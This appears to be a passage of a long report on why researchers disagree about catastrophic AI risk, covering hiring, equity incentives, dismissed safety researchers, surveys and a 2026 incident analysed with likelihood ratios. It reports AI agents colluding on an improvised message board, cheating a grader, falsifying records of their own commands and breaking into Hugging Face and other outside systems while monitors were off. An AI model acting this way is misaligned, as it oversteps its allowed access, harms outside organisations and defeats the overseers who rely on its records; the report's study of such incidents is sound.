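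Safety researchers should take the same courses, and practical training in current machine learning if they lack it. If their concern fell as they learned more, the skeptics would have evidence for their explanation too. Before the first lesson, both sides would have to write down which results would count against their explanation.

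## Tracing the effect of employer, career and research community

Unfamiliarity with the arguments seems to explain only a small part of the disagreement about catastrophic risk. Researchers also differ in where they work, what they stand to earn and whose opinions they hear every day. Each of these could be linked to their views through selection or influence. *Selection* occurs when people choose a job because of a view they already hold, or when an employer prefers to hire people with that view. *Influence* occurs when the job changes what they think. If one company's staff worry more than another's because of influence, moving people between the companies might narrow the gap. Moving them would change little if the gap came from selection, because they already differed before they were hired.

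### One researcher, two companies

Jacob Coxon trained models at both OpenAI and Anthropic. When he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first", because they believe that no one else will act responsibly. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over ‘out of control’ AI fears* gives his wording in full. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, left out the word "many", which made the remark about OpenAI's staff in general.

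He said that colleagues at Anthropic called the present "crunch time" and "endgame", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. A newcomer who hears such phrases every week may start to think in those terms. Fortune reported in October that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spends up to 40% of his time on the company's culture.

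According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026), neither company immediately answered a request for comment, although Anthropic had recently promised to put safety before speed when the two conflict. The most direct replies came from Anthropic employees speaking for themselves, including Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who leads a team that works on overseeing models. Marks wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, which supports Coxon's account of the race. Nolan reports that two days before the resignation, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that a race toward self-improving AI was risky. Pachocki favored both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules. At least one of OpenAI's leaders therefore understood the stakes, but this doesn't contradict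 a claim about "many" of its staff.

Others who left OpenAI have made similar complaints. Jan Leike, who resigned in May 2024 as co-leader of its long-term safety team, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, answered that the company would accept later release dates if a model had not reached its safety bar, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Around the start of October 2026, David Robinson also resigned from OpenAI and criticized its risk culture, Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* reported. These accounts partly support one another, but all come from people unhappy enough to leave. Leike was also describing how leaders divided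 up resources, not what most employees believed.

Coxon can reliably report what colleagues told him, but he can't say how many people at either company agreed with them. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, and he worked on *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He joined in about May 2026, so he got to know his colleagues there during the summer when agents from both companies broke into outside systems. People at OpenAI may also have become more worried that summer, after he had left.

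Selection clearly played a part in his own case. He moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety work and found its efforts sincere, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays a Wall Street Journal interview. He left because he concluded that no company could build such systems responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. His accusation against Anthropic is therefore mainly a forecast of how competition will affect it, which people who have never worked there can also assess.

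### Incentives to stay calm and incentives to sound alarmed

Employees at frontier developers may have a lot of money at stake. Nolan reported in September that Anthropic might go public at a valuation approaching $2 trillion and that OpenAI was aiming for more than $1 trillion. Willison (2026) noted on his weblog that by November Anthropic had begun its roadshow, the presentations to investors that come before a share sale. A researcher whose savings consist of company shares has a financial reason not to conclude that the company should stop.

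Shares discourage some kinds of dissent more than others, though. Suppose a researcher owns $4 million of shares outright and will receive another $4 million if she stays for a year. If she gives a public warning that lowers the company's value by 1%, she loses $40,000 on the shares she owns. If she resigns, she gives up the second $4 million. Ordinary equity therefore discourages leaving much more than speaking out. But if the company can cancel the shares of people who criticize it, a public warning may also cost her millions.

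OpenAI once had a provision for canceling departing employees' equity. According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI gets defensive after losing top safety researchers*, Altman said in May 2024 that it should never have been in any company document and that he had not known about it. The next month, seven former and four current OpenAI employees, most of them anonymous, signed a letter asking AI companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism and to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with their boards. Techopedia's *OpenAI Defends its Safeguards and Safety Record* reported that OpenAI responded that its employees had the right to criticize it openly.

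Coxon left Anthropic two months before he would have received any shares, so it is hard to argue that he was promoting the company for profit. He still owns shares in OpenAI, which might gain if Anthropic suffered, but he was at least as critical of OpenAI.

Some employees take precautions against their own incentives. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, a researcher moving from a major funder of AI safety work planned to live so that quitting, or seeing the shares lose value, would be comfortable, but acknowledged that the incentives could still be distorting. A commenter asked why someone whose job includes evaluating Anthropic's model should take shares at all, since an honest evaluation might greatly reduce their value. Other employees say that equity hardly affects their decisions, and some have pledged part of it to charity. They may be right, but people are poor judges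 of their own bias, so it would be better to measure what they do when their financial position changes.

Critics, by contrast, see incentives for AI companies to emphasize catastrophic risk. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, says doomsday arguments tempt the companies because they help "recruit certain types of folks", as quoted in Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end*. Skeptics cited by ETV Bharat think the warnings make the companies' products seem all-powerful. According to the Los Angeles Times, cynics think the leading companies want regulation that would make it harder for new competitors to emerge.

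Some direct evidence supports the recruitment theory. Another Axios *Scoop* (2026), published in August, reports that every candidate at Anthropic has a culture interview, which now includes a question about putting the company's mission ahead of its future share price. One applicant remembered being asked how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its AI work for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Another wrote on an anonymous forum that they had answered that they would not be happy, and the interviewer didn't seem to like it. Two former employees said the question was not always part of the process, so Anthropic may have selected its earlier staff somewhat differently.

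This shows that Anthropic selects people who at least say they would give up money for safety. Some may only have learned what to say, since Axios also reports that candidates pay thousands of dollars for coaching before interviews at such companies. The question doesn't show that anyone invented the danger to attract these people, because a company whose leaders sincerely feared AI would ask it too. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence also counts against the marketing theory, because a company wouldn't normally tell future customers that.

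Readers can't be sure from a company's legal documents whether its executives mean what they say. Companies that go public in the United States must describe their risks to investors, and lawyers have good reason to include remote risks because investors can sue over an omission. A paragraph about extinction in Anthropic's prospectus would therefore be weak evidence that its executives expect extinction.

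Skeptics also have financial interests. Yann LeCun has founded a company to build a different kind of AI system, which would benefit if investors came to see today's language models as a dead end. Mediafax reports that Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta competes with OpenAI and Anthropic, opposes the slowdown their leaders have called for. Anyone who discounts warnings from people with a financial interest should discount skeptics' reassurances for the same reason.

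### Private fears and public statements

Coxon says that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. The marketing theory predicts that they sound more alarmed in public than they are. An anonymous survey could test both claims by comparing employees' answers with public statements by the same people, or by people in the same jobs. Until someone does this, private conversations are unreliable evidence, because a remark over dinner that "we're all going to die" is not a probability estimate, and worried people tend to confide in others who are worried.

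In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI made the gap between private and public views harder to measure. The company had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, and they claimed that it was punishing them for speaking out or for working with outside researchers. All three had posted in September about safety risks or the need to slow down, according to Reporter.gr's *H OpenAI αρνείται ότι απέλυσε ερευνητές που προειδοποιούσαν για τους κινδύνους*. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives the fullest account of what each of them said:

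- Balesni said he was told in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organizations. He denies that he shared any of the company's intellectual property.
- Korbak was the technical contact for an outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack by METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risk. He said OpenAI gave the way he communicated with METR as its only reason, and put nothing in writing.
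- Wang said OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email. She had once needed access to that inbox for her work, she said, and had been unable to get the access removed.

OpenAI said that the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information more than once, and that their work with the outside group was only part of it. It also said it agreed with the recommendations in a letter they had sent its leaders. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, it denied that the decisions had anything to do with raising safety concerns.

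The public evidence can't settle why OpenAI fired the three researchers. Jason Wolfe and Aidan Clark, who also work there, expressed worries publicly in September and kept their jobs, which counts somewhat against the idea that posting was enough to get someone fired. However, the researchers' main complaint concerns their contact with outside groups, and OpenAI has not published the details that colleagues or outsiders would need to check it. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, some colleagues may therefore decide that it is safer to say less. Outsiders would then hear fewer concerns from OpenAI's staff, even though the staff were no less worried than before.

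### Safety research as a community

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argued in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) that more than a shared research question holds the field of AI safety together. They traced the field through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, and described its roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. A student might read about extinction on a forum, get career advice from people who take the risk seriously, and later win a grant from a funder who shares their view. Each step can both select people who already agree and strengthen their agreement.

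Most specialists, including heart surgeons, have their own conferences, funders and vocabulary, so having them doesn't show that a community's concerns are unfounded. The community's structure can explain why its members use the same arguments, but the arguments still need to be judged on their merits. Members also make different decisions. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how Amodei and other safety researchers at OpenAI trained progressively larger language models, up to one with 1.5 billion parameters, and helped establish that larger models perform predictably better. People who shared a concern about AI helped speed up its development, and others in the same community still criticize them for it.

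Safety researchers and researchers on ethics and social harm rarely work together. In *Mind the Gap!* (2025), Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller examined 6,442 papers from twelve major conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within one of the two communities. About 5% of the papers accounted for over 85% of the links between them, so most of the connections could be lost if a few people moved to other work.

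How striking the 80% is depends on the sizes of the two groups. If each had half the researchers and people chose co-authors at random, 50% of collaborations would stay within a group. If one group had 80% of the researchers, the figure would be

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68,

or 68%, without anyone avoiding the other side. Authors also tend to work with people who use the same methods, whatever they think about extinction. Separation of this kind may help disagreements last, because people rarely have to defend their assumptions to a co-author who rejects them, but counts of joint papers can't show that it caused the disagreements.

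Safety researchers disagree a good deal among themselves, as 17 interviews published by the research organization FAR AI show. McLean conducted them between March 2023 and February 2024, before today's agents existed. Seven interviewees expected the first human-level AI to be roughly a scaled-up language model, and four expected something quite different. One of the four, Daniel Filan, recalled that many people had expected general intelligence to look like AlphaGo after that program succeeded at the board game Go. He thought enthusiasm for language models might be the same mistake.

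The interviewees also disagreed about how quickly events would unfold. Four thought a very rapid takeoff was likely once AI can do AI research, and one thought it unlikely. David Krueger found it highly plausible that the world would go from looking normal to having superhuman systems out of control in less than a month, while Ajeya Cotra expected the transition to take between several months and a couple of years. Seven at least partly accepted the story that misaligned AI would take over, and two explicitly rejected it. Others worried more about extreme inequality or people gradually losing influence over their institutions.

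These counts are minimums because McLean didn't raise every topic with everyone. He chose people partly for diversity of opinion, all of them already took existential risk at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from MIRI was available, so the interviews can't show whether the community makes people worry. But the members he interviewed didn't all repeat the same views, and several criticized their own field as insular, too theoretical or short of independent thought. Some thought the field's support for the leading AI companies had been a mistake, and others thought the same of its campaigning for a pause.

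A skeptic might find it suspicious that people reach the same conclusion for such different reasons. They may have already held the conclusion when they joined and found their own reasons for it afterwards. There may also really be several ways for disaster to happen, so a person can doubt one and still be worried. An interviewer could help distinguish these explanations by asking each person to suppose that their main scenario was impossible. Someone who puts 15% on catastrophe, mostly through takeover, should then lower that figure considerably, and if it stays at 15%, it didn't depend on the takeover argument.

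### Seniority, specialism and country

Marks wrote that at AI companies "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If he is right, senior people may worry more because they see unreleased models and know how thin the safety plans are. They may also have been more worried from the start. The Los Angeles Times says the debate over safety was one reason people left OpenAI to found Anthropic, so worry was part of why some of Anthropic's most senior staff joined. Axios reports that Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. A company could therefore have the pattern Marks describes even if nobody's opinion had changed since joining.

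Outside the companies, seniority seems to matter less. In the first AI Impacts survey, in 2016, neither seniority nor citation count predicted when researchers expected human-level machines. That result concerns timing rather than danger, and the survey reached few people who could have had early access to today's models.

Evidence on specialisms is patchy because surveys of different fields ask different questions. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) reports a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced today's chatbots. Julian Michael and colleagues ran it in May and June of that year, before ChatGPT was released. Of the respondents, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. That figure can't be compared with the AI Impacts medians, because a person can find an event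 plausible and still give it a 1% chance. Comparing specialisms would require asking researchers in robotics, computer vision, language and security the same question in the same month.

The clearest difference by country is in timing. In 2016, researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. The medians were 28 years for China and 76 for the United States. Both gaps are more than twice as large as the change in the survey's overall forecast between 2016 and 2024. Researchers who first studied in Asia also gave higher risk estimates, which doesn't fit the idea that alarm about AI is mainly a Western preoccupation.

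Many of these researchers, however, have spent their careers in the United States, so a first degree in Beijing doesn't show where someone works now. Translation and different ideas of what counts as human-level may also explain part of the gap. Some eminent Chinese scientists share the concern. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, joined Hinton and Bengio in a 2024 *Science* article that warned of extreme risks from AI. But his view doesn't show what staff at Chinese frontier developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba think, and there seems to be no published anonymous survey of them.

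Nobody has measured how many AI researchers in China worry about losing control of AI, and this gap affects decisions in the United States. Coxon told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia of China", and of OpenAI, which helped people justify pushing ahead. If American researchers believe that hardly any of their Chinese colleagues worry about losing control, racing may look to them like the responsible choice.

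### What researchers think their colleagues believe

Researchers can badly misjudge opinion within their own field. Michael and colleagues also asked their 480 respondents to predict how others would answer. Only 17% agreed that scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in NLP, but respondents expected 47% to agree. They also underestimated how many colleagues considered the structure of language important. Language models have changed enormously since 2022, so these results are out of date as a record of opinion. They still show that a field can overestimate a view's popularity by 30 percentage points, perhaps because the people who held it were unusually visible.

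The same could easily happen with opinions about extinction risk. Coxon said "the consensus" within Anthropic was that the next year or two would be crunch time for humanity, but he had been there for four months and may have talked mostly with people who shared his fears. A skeptic whose friends laugh at such claims may likewise underestimate how common those fears are. People who think they are alone in worrying, or in not worrying, have a reason to stay quiet, and their silence reinforces everyone else's mistaken impression.

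Correcting such mistakes would take little effort. A company or conference could ask everyone for their own estimate of the risk and for the share of their colleagues they think would put it at 10% or more, then publish the two sets of answers side by side. Any report would have to keep the two questions separate, so that nobody repeats the mistake over LEAP's 23%.

### How to tell selection from influence

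Tracing these effects requires surveying the same people more than once. An outside team would survey new employees anonymously before their first day, then every six months, and again after they leave. The table shows employees' average estimates of catastrophic risk at two companies, using invented figures.

| | Everyone hired, at hiring | Those who stayed two years, at hiring | Those who stayed, after two years |
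|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 12% | 14% | 16% |
| Company B | 6% | 5% | 8% |

In this example, the staff of company A are 8 points more worried than those of company B after two years. Hiring and departures account for the whole gap, though a visitor might attribute it to A's influence on its staff. The gap was already 6 points when they were hired. Departures added 3 points, because A lost its calmer recruits, which raised its average by 2, and B lost its more worried ones, which lowered its average by 1. Influence reduced the gap by 1 point, because the people who stayed at B became 3 points more worried and those who stayed at A only 2.

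Opinions can also change everywhere at once, as they probably did in the summer of 2026, so the survey needs a comparison group. Candidates who narrowly failed the final interview are a good choice, because they resemble those who narrowly passed. If the people Anthropic hired became more worried over the following year and the rejected candidates did not, working at Anthropic is a likely cause. With 100 people in each group, the survey would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 20 percentage points, for example if 60% of one group and 40% of the other put the risk at 10% or more. Detecting a difference of 10 points would take about four times as many people.

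The survey team could use share schedules to test the effect of money. At Anthropic, new employees receive their first shares after six months, and after a public offering staff usually have to wait some months before they can sell. The team could compare anonymous answers and public statements just before and just after these dates. If people's private estimates stay the same but they speak more openly once they can sell, they had been holding back because of their shares. If their private estimates also rise, the money may have been affecting their beliefs.

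The team would need hiring and leaving dates, each person's type of work, the dates when shares vest or can be sold, and contact details for rejected candidates who agree to take part. Companies should never see individual answers, and answers from small teams would have to be combined so that managers couldn't guess who had said what. After the dispute at OpenAI, employees would also need a written promise, before the first questionnaire goes out, that answering it doesn't break any confidentiality rule.

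## Judging what an incident shows

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from several companies broke into computer systems that nobody had told them to enter, and the companies published accounts of what had happened. Researchers who disagreed about catastrophic risk now had the same evidence to consider, but many people on both sides concluded that it supported the view they already held.

### The incidents

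In July, OpenAI tested its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent must break into a program through a specific weakness. It launched tens of thousands of agents, intending each to work alone and without internet access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them had contacted each other on an improvised message board. In less than a week, these agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

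Many of the agents had an exercise with no known solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, which made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board. Most agents had already got the right answer by cheating, but they had read that the grader would also check how they got it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the grader. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check the method, so the attack gained them nothing.

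OpenAI's security team did not notice the intrusion until July 19, eight days after the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers and three days after Hugging Face announced it.

Other companies soon reported incidents too. Within days, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three outside organizations during testing, and Meta reported a similar case in early August, according to The New Indian Express. The same month, CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) reported that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken unauthorized actions in security evaluations. In September, Anthropic found a fourth case of a model entering someone else's systems, according to Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026).

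### Loss of control in miniature, or a badly run test

OpenAI called the July incident a "warning shot", and people who fear loss of control mostly agree. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, yet more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined it. OpenAI also found that unauthorized communication and elaborate cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had reinforced some of the cheating. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents had falsified part of the record of their own commands. They did this in small experiments meant to fool the automated grader, but human investigators rely on the same transcripts.

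On the other reading, a company ran a dangerous test carelessly. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed*, quotes the security specialist Dan Guido, who called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Klonick, a law professor, thinks OpenAI described its own negligence in a way that advertised its models. Heidy Khlaaf makes a similar argument in an interview that the AI Now Institute summarizes, blaming OpenAI for "sidelining very basic engineering practices". Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, told Scientific American that the test appeared to be neither well isolated nor well monitored. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* reported that security researchers thought the attack was loud, relied on old techniques and should have been stopped. (OpenAI's later account partly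 contradicts them about the techniques, since the agents also found flaws that nobody had known about.)

OpenAI's own findings support much of this criticism. The safeguards that protect its public products were not running in the test. One of its teams had seen an agent using a message board in late May, but those handling a related outage in July did not know what that meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs. When OpenAI later repeated the exercises with the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That claim deserves some caution, because OpenAI used what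 it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring.

Even if safeguards reduce break-in attempts a hundredfold, both readings remain possible. Suppose that 1,000 out of 20,000 agents would attempt a break-in with the safeguards off, and ten would with them on. One side can point to the 990 attempts the safeguards prevent, and the other can point out that a single agent started the message board in July.

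Neither side needs to claim that the agents were malicious. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The readings are also compatible. In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, the journalist Casey Newton argues that OpenAI is responsible for what its models did and that it does not fully control them. The remaining dispute is whether known safeguards, if companies apply them carefully, will hold against this year's agents and the next ones.

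OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions for the independent investigation, but these did not include four that matter most here: whether the safeguards were effective, how training produced the behavior, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI's report discusses most of these, but Wijk and colleagues did not see it before publication and did not check its claims. They had six days on site and far more material than they could read, so they left much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators say they cannot rule out that it misled them.

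### How one event leads to opposite conclusions

Probability theory has a rule for how much an event should change someone's mind. Call AI "dangerous" if agents will escape even careful control, and "manageable" if ordinary precautions will hold. The *likelihood ratio* is the chance of the event if AI is dangerous, divided by its chance if AI is manageable. The rule is then

odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio.

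Suppose an incident like July's had a 60% chance of happening if AI is dangerous and a 20% chance if it is manageable. Seeing the incident should then triple a person's odds that AI is dangerous. Someone who started at 50% had odds of 1 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or 75%. Someone who started at 2% had odds of 2 to 98, which become 6 to 98, or about 6%. Both people reasoned correctly from the same evidence and both now worry more, but the gap between them has grown from 48 percentage points to 69.

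People who start with the same estimate can end up with different ones if they disagree about the ratio. The table shows this for three people who each began at 20%.

| Likelihood ratio | What the person thinks of the incident | Probability of "dangerous" afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | likelier if AI is dangerous | 43% |
| 1 | equally likely either way | 20% |
| 1/2 | likelier if AI is manageable | 11% |

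Some real commentators resemble each of the three. The computer scientist Cal Newport is close to the middle row. He wrote that "nothing fundamentally surprising or scary happened", because ExploitGym exists to test whether AI can break into systems and OpenAI was careless about where it let the models try. If careless testing would lead to a break-in whatever the truth about AI, the ratio is about 1. But Newport wrote before the August reports, and he described one model with a plan to steal the answers. His argument explains the break-in much better than it explains why hundreds of agents with separate tasks cooperated, some at the risk of failing their own.

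The bottom row is roughly the view that Scott Alexander attributes to the economist Tyler Cowen in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*. On this view, if an AI goes rogue and does little damage, perhaps rogue AI is less harmful than people feared. Alexander answers that a mild cough shouldn't reassure a patient who has just learned he has early cancer. The patient should worry because doctors already know that cancer gets worse. Both sides expect AI agents to become more capable, but they disagree about whether people's control over them will keep up, so the comparison assumes part of what Alexander needs to show.

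Alexander's own opinion barely moved, and he found it hard to imagine being someone whose opinion did. His reason was nearly the opposite of Newport's: he had already considered it only "just barely" plausible that AI would never try to hack people. For someone who starts at 95%, a likelihood ratio of 3 raises the probability only to 98%. Two people can therefore both say they learned nothing from the July event, one because he thinks it was no evidence and the other because he was already almost certain.

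The ratio also depends on how much detail the description of the event includes. Ratios for separate details can be multiplied only if each detail adds new evidence once the others are known. A worried reader might list the message board, the number of agents, the falsified records, the attack itself and the slow detection, judge each twice as likely if AI is dangerous, and multiply the five ratios to get 2⁵ = 32, enough to raise a 20% estimate to 89%. But if impossible exercises and missing monitors largely produced all five, the right ratio may be not much more than 2. The same caution applies to the cases at Anthropic and Meta, to the extent that the companies ran similar tests with similar gaps.

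### What each reading predicted

If the July incident was a small-scale loss of control, we would expect agents to keep escaping even after companies tighten their security, to escape outside hacking tests too, and to become harder to catch. If it was an ordinary security failure, escapes should happen mainly where safeguards are off, and become rarer and shorter once companies switch them on.

The best test so far came on September 20. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on November 16, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* summarizes the complaint. After OpenAI had strengthened its security, an agent allegedly escaped its test environment during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before people stepped in. No court has tested these claims.

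If the account is accurate, each side's predictions were partly right. An escape in a training run after the improvements fits the first reading better, while detection within minutes, compared with more than a week in July, fits the second. The two-hour delay looks like a failure by the company, because OpenAI had written in August that staff should pause an activity if they could not dismiss a very severe alert within 30 minutes. Overall, the episode probably favors the first reading slightly because it shows that the first round of repairs was not enough, but an agent that only reaches a chatbot is weak evidence about catastrophe.

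Counts of incidents are harder to use. The complaint says OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 losses of control but had told investigators of more than 80. That does not mean there were 80 successful attacks. In September Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. These figures are evidently counts of different things. A total may also rise only because companies began searching old records after July. Without the number of test runs, nobody can tell whether escapes are becoming more frequent.

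Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI responded to the lawsuit by saying that it had investigated thoroughly and that all large developers face such risks. California's case depends on the idea that adequate safeguards would have worked, which is a less alarming reading of the incident than OpenAI's claim that the whole industry shares the problem.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei warned that it could become possible in 6 to 12 months for a swarm of agents to take over the internet. That period runs from March to September 2027, so the absence of a takeover in autumn 2026 does not count against his warning. In November, computer failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and the US aviation authority looked like early confirmation, and the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said a technology contact suspected superintelligence. But IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber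 Fears* reports that investigators and companies traced the failures to causes such as a router installation, a software bug and a lack of network capacity. Anyone who became more worried about AI because of the outages therefore has reason to return to their earlier level of concern.

### Two polls taken afterwards

Two polls from autumn 2026 are weak evidence of how the incidents changed expert opinion. For the first, Cybernews surveyed 103 authors of AI papers online between October 1 and 9. Playtech reports that 27 of them (26.2%) said AI capable of recursive self-improvement already exists. The definition required only that a system *contribute* to building a better version of itself, which could then continue the process with less human involvement. Some respondents may have been thinking of models that write code for their developers. Even if the 103 had been a random sample of the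 field, the true share could be from about 18% to 35%.

When asked to choose the greatest risk of the next ten years, 37.9% of respondents chose misuse by people, 28.2% chose effects on society such as concentrated power, and 20.4% chose misaligned AI. Yet 63.7% found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. As in the larger surveys, many respondents took a danger seriously without ranking it first.

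In the Cybernews survey, 39.2% wanted frontier development to slow down and another 15.7% wanted a temporary halt, a total of 54.9%. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, 34% preferred a slower pace. AI Impacts asked which pace would make people most optimistic, while Cybernews asked what should happen to the most advanced systems, and the two recruited their respondents differently. The 21-point difference therefore shouldn't be reported as a jump in support for slowing down after the Hugging Face attack.

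In November the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology gave the highest answers, from 60% to 80%. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence very weak, and a third group said that too little is known to give a number. The three professors may well have influenced one another, so their answers are weaker evidence than three independent judgments would be. Leaving out everyone who declined to estimate would also hide a position, since thinking that nobody can know the chance is different from putting it at 1% or 50%.

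Neither poll has a comparable earlier round, so neither shows whether opinion changed after the events of July. Measuring such a change would require asking the same people the same question before and after an incident. The Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel is well placed to do this for the next incident.

### A report that both sides could use

People on both sides already want better incident reports. Klonick points out that people can support mandatory reporting, independent audits and liability because companies sometimes cut corners, even if they don't think models are about to go rogue. METR, whose staff take loss of control very seriously, has published a list of what an investigation should establish. The Decoder reports that the list includes which models were involved, which safeguards were active, whether there was any deception or collusion, what role training played,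 and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes. The table adds several items based on the arguments above, with entries for July.

| What to record | The July attack | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Number of runs, and what counts as one incident | tens of thousands of agents launched; about 1,200 in contact; about 700 attacking | whether escapes are becoming more common |
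| Task and instructions | use one given weakness; many exercises impossible | how far agents went beyond their orders |
| Safeguards on, off or missing | product safeguards and reasoning monitors not running | whether precautions failed or nobody took them |
| Repeat of the test with safeguards on | tendency to break in fell more than 100 times, by OpenAI's own measurement | whether known precautions are enough |
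| Dates of first sign, alert and response | late May; July 19; OpenAI began stopping test runs on July 19 | how much warning people get |
| Agents that refused, and agents that hid their actions | some refused; about 7% of transcripts partly falsified | whether later agents will be harder to catch |
| Harm confirmed by the victim | five datasets linked to hacking tests accessed; credentials taken | how serious the event was |
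| Questions investigators did not examine | training, safeguards, wider pattern, worse behavior | what nobody has yet checked independently |

Companies should also report attempts that safeguards stopped. If they publish only the cases where safeguards failed, skeptics will rightly object that the record makes control look worse than it is.

A report also has to show its corrections. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the companies revised their accounts during the summer, and that a dated correction preserves what they knew at each stage. Hugging Face, for instance, softened its statement that the agents had been looking for answer keys. People who formed their opinion in July and never saw the revisions are still arguing from accounts that differ slightly from the revised ones.

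Independent review will be harder to secure than a good reporting form. In November OpenAI announced that METR, Apollo Research and two other groups would get access to its internal systems. Inc. Russia reports that Apollo can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI may withhold some material. Skeptics and worried researchers could both suspect that OpenAI withheld the most important evidence.

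Finally, both sides need to state their likelihoods before the next report appears. Suppose they agree that a serious break-in with every safeguard running has a 30% chance within a year if AI is dangerous, and a 2% chance if it is manageable. The ratio is 15, so such an event would raise a person's probability that AI is dangerous from 2% to 23%. A year without one would have a ratio of 70/98, or about 0.71, and would lower that probability from 50% to 42% for someone who started at 50%.

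## Running a structured exchange between people who disagree

People who write down their likelihoods before an incident can check afterwards whether they kept to them. A structured exchange applies the same discipline to an argument by having people from both sides record their estimates, explain their reasons to each other, look for questions whose answers would change their minds, and then record their estimates again.

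The Forecasting Research Institute has run two such exchanges that cover AI. The first was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists made predictions about AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics between June and October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages, with incentives for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The median AI expert gave AI a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of causing extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports "minimal convergence of beliefs" during the tournament.

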